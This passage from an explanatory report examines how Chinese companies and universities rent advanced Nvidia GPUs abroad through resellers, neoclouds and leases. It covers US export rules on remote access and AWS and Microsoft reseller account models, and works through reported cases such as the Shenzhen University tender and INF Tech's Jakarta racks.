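# How resellers, GPU marketplaces and foreign-registered accounts hide Chinese cloud customers

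## How rented computing is sold and who stands between the chip and the user

Companies and universities in China can use advanced American AI chips by renting time over the internet on machines in other countries. Sometimes the company that runs the machines knows who is using them. In other cases a reseller, a small cloud company, an online marketplace or a firm registered in a third country holds the contract, and the operator's records don't name the end user, the organisation whose work runs on the chips. The United States has restricted shipments of these chips to China since October 2022, but its export rules largely did not restrict remote use until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

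### Chips, clusters and accounts

Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, which requires many small calculations at once, as does training an AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after GPUs. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Washington bars the export of Nvidia's most advanced lines, Blackwell and Rubin, to China. In 2026 it loosened the restrictions on a less powerful chip, the H200, and it takes 25% of the sales.

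A single GPU is enough for a student project, but training a large model takes hundreds or thousands that constantly exchange results. Manufacturers therefore mount several GPUs in a server (eight is common), and a very fast network joins the servers into a cluster so that one job can run across all of them. The need for this network limits which sellers can serve a customer training a large model. A thousand GPUs, each in a different building, can't replace a thousand in one hall for that job, though they may work well for many small ones.

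A cloud provider operates the machines and sells computing time on them. The largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google; smaller ones that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds. A customer deals with a provider through a cloud account, which is essentially a name, a payment method and credentials (passwords or cryptographic keys). Anyone with the credentials can use the machines, so an account can be in one company's name while someone at another company, in another country, uses it.

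Providers often use software they control to divide one physical server among several customers. Large AI customers may instead rent bare metal, meaning whole servers that the customer runs alone, with its own operating system and tools. The provider then maintains the hardware but sees little of what the customer does on it.

Someone who buys chips pays for the hardware up front, takes delivery, arranges electricity and cooling, and leaves a name on the shipping documents. A renter pays by the hour or month, or commits to a year or more, and receives credentials. The chips stay where they are, and the renter sends data to them and gets back the results, including the finished model if the job was to train one. John Villasenor's early paper on the problem, *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (2011), lists the ordinary attractions of renting as more flexibility, lower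 cost and a wider choice of services, from shared machines that are often in several places. These attractions have nothing to do with export controls. A start-up that needs a cluster for only three months, for example, has good reason to rent rather than buy.

### From the chip owner to the end user

Suppose a company in Shenzhen is developing a speech model and wants to rent 512 GPUs for three months. The machines are in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Up to six parties can be involved in the deal, although one company often fills several roles.

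The chip owner is at the top of the chain. It bought the servers from a manufacturer or distributor and signed a purchase contract. Where the seller or the export rules required it, the owner also signed statements about where the chips would go and who would use them. The owner may be the cloud provider itself, or an investor or leasing company that has never operated servers and earns its income from lease payments. Such an investor or leasing company knows the provider's name and credit record, but perhaps nothing about the provider's customers.

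The servers stand in somebody's building. A data centre operator leases floor space and supplies power, cooling, guards and a network connection, usually for a charge that depends on how much electricity the tenant reserves. Its staff can see which racks are running hot. They cannot see who has logged in, and their lease gives them little reason to care. (Many providers own their buildings, and then this link disappears into the next.)

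The provider signs a service agreement with whoever opens the account and charges for GPU-hours or for a reserved block of machines. It has more technical information than any other party: the account name, payment details, users' internet addresses, and how heavily and how long the machines are used. That may not be enough to know the customer. As early as 2008, a company told the US export-control agency that a firm selling computing capacity could not see what application its customer was running.

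A broker or a reseller may stand between the provider and the customer, and which one it is affects what each party knows about the others. A broker introduces a customer to a provider with idle machines and takes a commission. The provider and customer then usually contract with each other directly, so both names are on the contract. A reseller buys computing from the provider under its own name, sells it on under a separate contract and keeps the margin. The provider deals with the reseller as its customer, and only the reseller has both names on file. If the reseller sells to a second reseller, which then sells to a company in Shenzhen, it is possible that no single firm has a record of the whole chain. A GPU marketplace is an online platform where many independent owners offer machines to strangers. It takes a cut of each rental and may hold more information about either side than they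 hold about each other.

The account holder is the party the provider has on record. It accepts the terms of service, receives the credentials and owes the money. It is usually also the end user, but it can be a reseller or a Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in, for example, Singapore. A reseller earns a margin on the account, while a subsidiary may earn nothing because it only signs for the group. Either one knows who it gave the credentials to, or at least who the next party in the chain is.

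The company in Shenzhen is the last party in the chain. It signs a contract with the party directly before it and pays that party. It may have chosen the data center in Johor after a site visit, or it may know only that someone has offered it 512 GPUs of a given model at a given price.

Each contract or invoice in such a chain is between a seller and its direct buyer, so information travels one step at a time. A provider can bar a reseller by contract from serving certain customers, and the reseller can pass the same clause to its own buyers. The provider then relies on the word of the reseller, which makes its money by selling as much as it can.

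### Why US rules treated rental as no export

American export controls developed around things that cross borders. In late 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the controls, how they applied to selling computing power over the internet. The agency's reply, a letter dated 13 January 2009 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009), governed the subject for almost eighteen years.

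BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user, so the service falls outside the regulations. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or technical manuals that are not public, the regulations do cover that transfer. The provider does not become the exporter of data merely because a foreign user computed it on the provider's machines. Because the service lay outside the regulations, the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

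The exceptions depended on what the provider knew. Americans could not knowingly give direct help, by selling goods or services, to missile work in certain listed countries or to chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Legally, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not ignore an obvious weapons programme. BIS added that Treasury Department sanctions might require a separate licence for some places and people. Outside those cases, a provider that knew nothing about its customer was not liable.

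The applicant for the 2009 letter had described loose pools of machines in which nobody could tell which computer was serving which user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on that description when it declined to apply one existing restriction on computer access to cloud services. The description does not fit a customer that rents an entire bare-metal cluster for a year, because everyone can identify the machines. The letter's main conclusion did not depend on the description, however, because the provider ships nothing in either case. BIS repeated the reasoning in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which covers software that foreign customers run on an American server without downloading it. The user sends data in and gets processed data back, and no software leaves the country, even when the user is a foreign government.

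Meanwhile, controls on the chips themselves grew stricter. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added to restrictions the agency first released on 7 October 2022. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operates. Exporters became unsure whether this requirement still applied when BIS decided in 2025 not to enforce a different chip rule, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did.

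A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to take delivery of even one restricted chip, but on the 2009 reasoning it could rent thousands of them from a provider across the strait in Johor. Most of the trade understood the rules as not covering who used a chip. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in the China Money Network article, nine days before the new rule took effect. His account of the shipping rules was slightly too simple, because for three years they had also depended on who received the shipment.

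Remote use had begun to enter the rules before then. When Washington opened the way for H200-class sales to China, the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) included a promise that the recipient would run rigorous know-your-customer checks, the kind banks make on account holders, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went much further, and requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply significant volumes of computing to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. (The text speaks of "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier documents had "artificial intelligence"; an executive order changed the term.)

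The legality of the older rentals is now in some dispute. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), says that until November 2026 export controls did not bar data centres from serving Chinese customers remotely, and that the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption without abolishing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that BIS, in issuing the rule, also made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If a Malaysian firm ordered chips specifically to fill a contract with a tenant in Beijing, a prosecutor could argue that the chips had been destined for that tenant all along. The 2009 letter covers the sale of computing time, but it is much less help to someone who shipped the hardware with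 a particular Chinese customer in mind.

### Why a customer goes through someone else

Some Chinese customers rented under another name even though rental had long been open to them. The structure of the trade suggests several motives, but it cannot show which applied to a given customer.

Some Chinese organisations are on the Entity List, the BIS register of parties that cannot be sent controlled US goods without a licence. On the 2009 reasoning, a listing did not turn a rental into an export. But providers depend on American chip suppliers and on banks, and their lawyers may well decide that no single tenant is worth putting those relationships at risk. Providers can also refuse or limit Chinese business as a matter of policy, and suppliers can press them to do so. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia's partners faced a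 51% non-Chinese quota. A provider close to such a limit has to turn Chinese customers away, which gives them a reason to return under a name that does not count towards it. A company may also want to avoid press coverage, particularly if it expects American politicians to see it.

Customers also use resellers for ordinary commercial reasons. A mainland company that wants to pay a foreign provider a large sum in dollars must deal with China's currency controls, whereas a local reseller will take yuan and issue an invoice that the company's accounts department recognises. Resellers that commit to a year of capacity can get a bulk price and divide the capacity among customers who want only a month. When chips are scarce, a good broker knows which clusters have recently fallen idle, while customers who apply directly to a provider have to wait in a queue.

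Customers who use a reseller for reasons of price, speed or payment have no reason to hide, unlike those who are on the Entity List, have been refused by a provider or fear publicity. The two kinds of deal can look identical to the provider, because in both a reseller signs, pays on time and asks for more machines. Resellers and brokers are common in software, telecommunications and ordinary cloud computing, where they offer credit, technical support and a contact who speaks the customer's language. A middleman is therefore weak evidence of concealment. The evidence is stronger when the middleman has no other customers, or no visible business besides holding the account.

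### Open rental, concealed rental and smuggling

Three things tend to run together in public argument about Chinese access to chips.

In open lawful rental, the chips went legally to a third country and stay there, the provider knows who the end user is, and the parties have any licence they need. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its Kimi K3 model.

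Concealed rental can use the same machines as open rental, but the provider does not know who the end user is because it sees only another name. A party may have lied, or nobody may have asked, which for most of the period nobody had to do. "Concealed" describes what the provider knows and does not by itself imply a crime. A false statement on an account form may break a contract or amount to fraud, while a breach of export law depends on the date, the amount of computing and what each party knew. Open rental is not necessarily legal either. Since November 2026, a provider may need a licence precisely because it knows who its Chinese tenant is.

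Smuggling brings the chips themselves to China, or to a buyer whom the rules bar, without the required licence. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Individual allegations can be hard to settle. The technology publication The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of chips that had been taken apart abroad and carried into China. According to China Money Network, Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and called it "far-fetched". Downing put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million in November 2026, which helps explain why renting appeals even to those who could find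 a smuggler.

An unlicensed shipment to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia also counts as smuggling, even if the chips never come near China, because the offence is the delivery itself. If that subsidiary then rents the machines out under a borrowed name, the same chips are also part of a concealed rental. Knowing only that a company "has access" to chips is therefore not enough to tell which of these occurred, if either. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Classifying that case would require knowing how the chips got to Thailand and whom the provider there believed it was serving.

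## Cloud resellers that hold the account for a Chinese customer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, run formal programmes for resellers. How much they know about a reseller's customer depends on the programme rules, which set whose name goes on the account, who has full administrative access, and what the reseller must tell the provider about the customer.

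### Two ways to own an AWS account

Suppose the company in Shenzhen with the speech model buys from a reseller in the AWS programme. The reseller holds a management account, also known as the payer account, and its customers work in accounts linked to it. AWS bills the reseller through the management account for the usage in all of them. The reseller then invoices each customer at a price the two have agreed, so the company in Shenzhen never pays Amazon.

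AWS offers its resellers two models, which differ in who owns the linked account. In the "end customer account model", the company in Shenzhen owns the account and has its own agreement with AWS, but arranges price and payment with the reseller. AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024), written for customers who buy through a distributor, says the account should carry the customer's full legal name and an email address at a domain the customer owns. The customer also keeps the root credentials, the master login that can change anything in the account. But the billing and tax details, including the address, are the distributor's, so a billing address is little help in identifying the user even when everyone has followed the rules.

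In the "solution provider account model", the reseller owns the linked accounts as well. Its agreement with AWS governs all use of them, it writes its own terms for its customers, and every account has an email address at its domain. The distribution terms of AWS (2021) describe a similar arrangement, in which the account is in the distributor's company name. A customer in Shenzhen then gets a login with limited powers, or the master login if the distributor has given AWS thirty days' notice. The distributor must prevent the customer from selling or transferring the login. AWS also treats an account as the seller's own if the seller opens it for a customer without written permission or fails to hand over the master login.

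An account in the reseller's name doesn't necessarily hide the customer from AWS. Under the 2021 terms, the distributor had to send AWS a monthly report on every account in the programme. The report gave the end customer's company name, email domain, city, country and postal code, whether it was a public body, and which seller had made the sale. So AWS should have had the Shenzhen company's name on file under either model. But the report's accuracy depended on the information the seller passed up, and the listed items describe the company that bought the service, not its owner. If the speech company had bought through a subsidiary in Singapore, an accurate report would have listed Singapore as the customer's country.

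Resellers can now register a customer through software. AWS's technical description of this step, *CreateRelationship*, lists what the reseller must enter, including the account number, a display name of up to 30 characters, and whether the customer is commercial or governmental. There is no field for a country or an owner, although AWS may get the country from the account itself.

AWS could also learn who is using the machines through technical support, since a customer whose training run keeps failing has to describe the problem to someone. Under what AWS calls partner-led support, the customer describes it to the reseller and never contacts AWS. Under the 2021 terms, a reseller could not list the customer as a support contact, and AWS could withdraw the arrangement from a reseller that did too little to stop customers from opening cases themselves. The reason is presumably commercial,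 since support is part of what the reseller sells, but the effect is that AWS's engineers do not deal with the Shenzhen company directly.

The reseller's side can see more. AWS's guide for customers describes two settings for linked accounts. One gives the distributor only the usage figures and invoices. The other gives it full control over what the customer's accounts can do, and may also let it read the customer's data.

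### Distributors, second resellers and Microsoft's version

There can be several companies between AWS and the customer. AWS also sells to distributors, which supply smaller resellers, and the chain can be longer still. Under a form contract from AWS (2018), a distributor had to settle terms with any further sellers, and with customers, "without any involvement of AWS". AWS then learns the customer's name only if every firm in the chain passes it on.

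Microsoft also has one-tier and two-tier chains. In the one-tier chain, a "direct-bill partner" buys from Microsoft and sells to the customer. In the two-tier chain, Microsoft sells to a distributor, which sells to an "indirect reseller". The indirect reseller sells to the customer and has no billing relationship with Microsoft.

A more important difference from AWS is that every customer must have its own agreement with Microsoft before a partner can place an order for it, according to Microsoft's overview of the programme. The partner enters the customer's legal name, address and a contact person. Microsoft then verifies these details, usually within three business days, and blocks new purchases until it has finished. The customer can accept the agreement online, or the partner can attest that the customer has accepted it. If the partner attests, Microsoft automatically emails the person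 the partner named as signatory.

In a two-tier chain, only the distributor can add the customer and attest to the agreement, not the indirect reseller, so the firm that vouches for the customer may never have dealt with it. Microsoft also limits partners to customers in their own sales region, based on where the customer company is located rather than where its owner is. Microsoft's *How to add a new customer record in Partner Center* requires a company registration number for customers in 24 countries, including India and Vietnam but not China.

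| | AWS, customer owns the account | AWS, reseller owns the account | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's agreement for using the service | With AWS | With the reseller | With Microsoft |
| Customer's invoice comes from | Reseller | Reseller | Reseller |
| Company name on the account | Customer | Reseller or distributor | Customer |
| Master login | Customer | Reseller or distributor, unless passed on | Partner creates the first login for the customer |
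| What the provider learns about the end user | Legal name and email domain | Name and location, in a monthly report (2021 distribution terms) | Legal name, address and a contact person |

An end user's name stays out of Microsoft's records only if someone enters a different company as the customer. A reseller-owned AWS account omits the name by design, and AWS relies on the reseller to report it. Both companies' reseller programmes bind only the firms that join them, so a company outside them can still open an ordinary account and give the credentials to someone else.

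### Sanctioned companies and rented chips in 2023

The best-known early report of Chinese companies reaching restricted chips through intermediaries appeared in the Financial Times on 8 March 2023, five months after the first chip controls. The article, by Eleanor Olcott, Qianer Liu and Demetri Sevastopulo, covered companies that the United States had put on the Entity List in 2019, mainly iFlytek, which makes voice-recognition software.

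ForkLog's *Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing* reports that unnamed iFlytek employees told the newspaper the company rented Nvidia A100 chips, then among the most sought-after for AI. They said that renting was expensive but workable, and that having the chips for long enough was much the same as owning them. SenseTime, a face-recognition company on the same list, instead bought hardware through subsidiaries that the list didn't name. It said that it complied with international trade standards.

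*Restricted Chips Slip Through*, a summary from the training company DeepLearning.AI, mentions an American company that offered Chinese firms A100s over the cloud because its lawyers believed the controls did not cover this. It also reports that AI-Galaxy, a cloud company in Shanghai, had bought its chips before the ban and charged $10 an hour for eight A100s. An executive at a cloud provider in Shenzhen said that many customers had approached the provider through shell companies, which have no real business of their own.

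The reporting doesn't prove that sanctioned firms used foreign clouds, though it is often cited as proof. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, pointed out that nothing in it showed the provider was outside China. AI-Galaxy's stock of A100s makes a domestic rental quite plausible. If iFlytek rented from a Chinese provider that had bought its chips before the export controls, the chips had entered China lawfully and no customer was hidden from a foreign provider. The executive's remark about shell companies is closer to evidence of a hidden customer, but that provider was also Chinese and evidently had a fair idea of who was renting its chips.

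### Fifty tender documents

Chinese universities and state institutes publish many of their purchases as tenders, which list what the institution wants, how much it will pay and often who won the contract. In August 2024, Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld of Reuters looked for cloud purchases in more than 50 tenders posted in public databases over the previous year (*Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*). They found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of the 11 named AWS, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries rather than directly to AWS.

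The count of 11 is a minimum for a small and unusually open group of buyers. It can't be used to estimate how common the practice was, because the 50 documents are not a random sample. Private companies don't have to publish tenders, and an institution that wanted to be discreet would be unlikely to name an American cloud in one.

In the clearest of the four cases, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, then about $28,000, on an AWS account that gave it access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, neither of which could lawfully be exported to China. An intermediary, Yunda Technology, supplied the account. The March 2024 tender did not specify the project, and neither the university nor Yunda answered Reuters' questions.

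A second tender helps estimate how much computing Shenzhen University's 200,000 yuan bought. In the companion list that Reuters published, the Southern University of Science and Technology, also in Shenzhen, paid 196,000 yuan for four months on one server with eight A100s. That is about 23,400 GPU-hours (eight chips for roughly 2,930 hours), at 8.4 yuan each. Shenzhen University's money would buy about 23,900 GPU-hours at this price, or 22,400 at AI-Galaxy's rate of $1.25 per GPU-hour. Neither is AWS's own price. If AWS and Yunda together charged twice as much, Shenzhen University got half the time, and hours on the newer H100 would presumably have cost even more.

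So the purchase is roughly equivalent to using one server for four months. The 512 GPUs that the speech company wanted in Johor would use that much computing time in two days. It is enough for a research group to adapt an existing model or run a series of experiments, but not to train a leading language model.

The other three AWS cases are weaker as evidence about chips:

- Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College, a vocational college, paid 85,000 yuan for an account that would give it access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. At the price above, the money would have paid for all 4,000 for about two and a half hours. AWS said that most of the tender was for skills training, and that the small part for cloud services used none of the restricted chips.
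- Zhejiang Lab, a state-run research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan because Alibaba could not supply enough computing for its language model. It told Reuters that it had not gone through with the purchase, which Reuters could not confirm.
- The National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA, which helps Chinese companies design chips, spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account. It wanted Claude 3, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, and not the chips themselves.

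As the Fujian case shows, a tender records what an account could access, and the buyer has some reason to make that sound impressive. Only the provider's usage records would show which machines the college actually ran. US export rules did not restrict the chip-design centre's rental, but Anthropic did not allow customers or end users in China, so getting the account through another party could still matter a good deal.

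Two of the remaining seven entities wanted OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens (the word fragments by which model companies charge) from a local supplier, and the car maker Changan looked for a Microsoft-authorised retailer to set up accounts. The other five wanted A100s, and Reuters did not link them to any particular American cloud. In a request far larger than any involving AWS, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. At the other university's price, that would cost about 24.5 million yuan a month. A computing centre in Hefei won the contract. Reuters could not find out whose machines it used, and they may have been in China. Two months after the tender, the United States put the university on the Entity List over quantum computing with possible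 military uses and work connected with China's nuclear programme.

It is unclear whether AWS knew about Shenzhen University, because Reuters did not report which account model Yunda used or whether Yunda was in an AWS programme. If the university owned its account, AWS had its legal name. If Yunda owned the account, AWS may have had the university's name in a report, or may have seen only Yunda's. The university was not hiding, since it had published the purchase, including the supplier and price. It could have used an intermediary because of a procurement rule or to get an invoice in yuan. Chinese customers could also reach American clouds without an intermediary. *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, by Osawa and Holmes in The Information, reported that Google and Microsoft were offering to rent Chinese companies Nvidia servers in data centres outside China.

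### Amazon's answer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) told Reuters that it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws, in providing services inside and outside China. Under the law as most people then read it, that was a sufficient answer. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in January 2024 requiring cloud companies to verify certain foreign users, but had not finalized it. In its statement, AWS did not say how much it knew about its Chinese resellers' customers.

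Amazon changed its marketing, but Reuters reported no change to the reseller programme. Amazon's Chinese-language posts for developers and clients had promoted "world-class AI models", and in May 2024 the head of AWS in Greater China had told a conference in Shanghai that its Bedrock service offered Claude 3. After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added a note to dozens of posts saying that some services were unavailable in its China regions. It also removed several promotional posts, including one about a Chinese games company that used Claude, and gave no reason. Two former executives said Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients, at home and overseas.

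### Changes to the programmes since 2025

Both companies have since changed their reseller terms, for reasons that seem to have little to do with China. On 19 November 2025, AWS began letting partners resell through a feature called Billing Transfer (AWS 2025). The partner takes over the customer's bill, but the customer keeps full control of its management account, which belonged to the reseller under the older models. AWS's *Best practices* adds that each organisation billed this way should contain only one customer's work. This gives AWS a clearer view of each customer than a reseller's account shared by several.

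The resale arrangement can considerably affect who has root access to an account. The reseller SoftwareOne had told customers in *AWS Account Resale Models* that it needed to own the root account because it was the party with the legal relationship to AWS. In April 2026, SoftwareOne (2026) wrote that the partner often holds root access under traditional resale, whereas the customer keeps it under Billing Transfer. Billing Transfer did not yet cover privately negotiated prices, which large buyers may well have. It also has not replaced the older models, and AWS's partner software still accepts accounts that belong to a distributor or a solution provider.

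Microsoft has concentrated on the resellers. Since September 2025, an indirect reseller has needed a verified identity in Microsoft's system before a distributor can credit it with a sale. If the identity check fails, the sale can't go through. From October 2025, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Solution Provider authorization requirements*, a firm that wants to buy directly from Microsoft must have spent a year as an indirect reseller, pass business vetting and show at least $1 million in annual sales through the programme. The earlier threshold was $300,000. Microsoft also began to block purchases for customers whose partners had attested to the agreement before April 2023 and not since. These measures make it harder to set up a sham reseller and give Microsoft more recent contact details for customers, but they don't require anyone to disclose who owns the customer.

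### Whether Chinese institutions still buy this way

There is little evidence about the practice after 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Reuters review. The closest is Bloomberg's examination of documents from Chinese universities and laboratories with military ties that wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. Some tried to buy the chips through brokers, and others sought contracts to rent their computing power. The earliest document was from June 2025, and the efforts continued into 2026, often for fairly small quantities. These efforts resemble those of the 2024 buyers in size and method. But the documents record attempts, and a contract to rent computing power could just as easily be with a Chinese data centre as with a reseller of AWS. The university purchases that Kondi traced for C4ADS were of chips, so they don't show whether universities still rent through resellers.

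China's largest technology companies seem to have had less use for account resellers. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) describes them leasing whole overseas data centres from non-Chinese owners, openly and, at the time, lawfully. An intermediary with an AWS account is more useful to a laboratory that wants one server than to a company that needs thousands of chips for months and negotiates directly with their owner.

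The November 2026 restrictions on remote access, reported in the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), may change who needs a middleman. Chinese AI companies were already rushing to secure Nvidia capacity the week before, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). By 26 November, chip sellers were telling neoclouds that they would get no GPUs if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). A large company that could lease under its own name in 2025 now has a motive to rent under another name, and neoclouds and brokers deal in the quantities it needs.

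## Smaller overseas cloud companies and brokers that rent whole clusters

In the best-documented rentals of whole clusters to Chinese companies, someone found the tenant before the chips were bought. The provider might be a neocloud, a telecoms company or a former bitcoin miner backed by investors, and it usually knew who its customer was. Chip designers and server makers, higher up the supply chain, could be unaware of the tenant.

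### Why the tenant comes first

A cluster loses value quickly, and it earns its owner nothing without a tenant. Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) puts the economic life of a GPU at three to five years, which a new generation of hardware can shorten. A loan against GPUs therefore can't run for decades like a loan against a building. Even so, lenders had put more than $11 billion into neoclouds buying Nvidia chips, according to press reports it cites.

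Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024, is one example. In July 2025, according to an article carried by the crypto exchange MEXC, it agreed to buy 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for $272 million, for a site in Osaka. A three-year customer contract worth $406 million supported the purchase. If the customer rents all 5,000 chips around the clock for three years, it pays about $3.09 per GPU-hour. The rent exceeds the price of the chips by $134 million, from which Datasection has to cover electricity, space, staff and interest. A single year without a customer would cost it $135 million in rent, slightly more than that difference, so few investors would buy the chips before finding a customer.

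A broker may find the tenant, or the server vendor may, because it makes the sale only if the buyer can pay.

A disputed loan inside China gives some idea of what a lender looks at. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers, seen by Bloomberg, for 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang. Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that presents itself online as a drone distributor, borrowed 200 million yuan (about $30 million) from a Beijing bank to buy the servers. As security it offered the servers and a contract under which Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, would pay 432 million yuan in rent, more than twice the loan. The bank therefore had the tenant's name on file. Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro said they did no business with the firms involved.

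The bank's information may be wrong. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The servers are also in China, and Bloomberg could not confirm that anyone had a US licence to send them there, so the case raises a question of smuggling that a cluster in Jakarta or Osaka does not. Bloomberg estimated the rent at about four and a half times the going US rate. A company facing that price at home has a strong reason to rent abroad.

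### How a lease passes the computing on

Suppose the speech company in Shenzhen now wants its 512 GPUs in Johor for three years instead of three months. A neocloud signs a contract with the company, borrows against the contract, orders 64 servers with eight GPUs each and rents space for them in a data centre. When the servers are running, the neocloud gives the company the credentials to all 64 but still owns the hardware.

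Moving data to a rented overseas cluster can be cumbersome. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, report that in March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, where they planned to build a model and take it home. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June that it was verifying the reports (Fortune, 2025), so it evidently had no register of tenants to check.

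The neocloud's tenant can also sublet the cluster. A trading firm in Hong Kong, for example, can lease the 64 servers and sublet them to the company in Shenzhen. Nothing in the data centre has to change except who holds the credentials. The trading firm takes on the risk that the cluster will sit empty, and charges for that risk. AWS's 2021 distribution terms required distributors to report their end customers every month, but a private lease requires this only if the parties write it in. The neocloud may forbid subletting, allow it only if it approves each new user, or leave it unrestricted as long as the tenant pays on time.

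The chip seller normally can't see who uses the chips after the neocloud takes delivery. The sale paperwork covers who is buying the hardware, where it will be installed and what the buyer has promised about its use. The lease to Shenzhen is a separate contract between two other companies, and before November 2026 US rules gave the seller little reason to ask for it. The seller may still know about the tenant, especially if it introduced the tenant to the neocloud. A sublease can also hide the user from the neocloud, which knows the trading firm but perhaps not the company whose work is running.

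### INF Tech and the 32 racks in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced how the company got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell to it. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* follows the deal from one party to the next.

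Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres sold 32 Nvidia GB200 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, so Indosat received 2,304, at roughly $43,000 each. The chips were in place, and probably running, at Indosat's Jakarta site by October 2025.

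Sources told the newspaper that Aivres first found Indosat a client, INF Tech. Representatives of Fudan University took part in the negotiations between INF and Indosat, but only INF signed the contract. Indosat went ahead with the purchase after INF signed. By finding a customer, Aivres solved Indosat's main commercial problem and secured its own sale. Indosat was the buyer, owner, host and provider.

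Three of the companies answered the newspaper's questions:

- Nvidia said that its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received their shipments. It also defended the Trump administration's policy and criticised the Biden-era controls.
- INF said that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls.
- Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, responded to a question about Chinese customers by saying that the company works with multinationals. All foreign customers face the same regulation, he said, whether American or Chinese, and "if it clears all the regulations, we support it."

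Nvidia's answer concerns its partners, which would cover Aivres and Indosat but not necessarily their tenant, INF. It leaves open whether Nvidia knew about INF before the racks shipped. If it did not, it lost track of the user at the first sale, since Aivres knew who the machines were for and could have told Nvidia. Sinha also answered in general terms, and neither named INF nor denied serving it.

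Indosat knew INF was the customer because INF had signed in its own name, and Aivres knew too. The public learned of it from a newspaper, but INF had not deceived its provider. Fudan's role is less clear. It may have attended the negotiation because its professor founded the company, or because its own researchers expected to use the chips. In the second case, Fudan would be an end user not named in the contract, but nobody has reported that its work ran in Jakarta.

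Lawyers considered the deal completely legal. Indosat, INF and Fudan were not on the Entity List, and the buyer was headquartered in Indonesia, so the 2023 restriction on companies headquartered in China did not apply to the delivery. According to Tom's Hardware, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented the arrangement if the Trump administration had put it into effect.

The weakest point in the legal case is that INF signed before Indosat bought the racks, so someone could argue that the chips were meant for INF all along. That argument would have to overcome the fact that Indosat, an Indonesian company, bought the racks, owns them and keeps them in Indonesia. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* obscures this by saying the racks "made their way to China via an Indonesian company", when INF could take home only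 the chips' output.

### Derek Aw's servers in Brisbane

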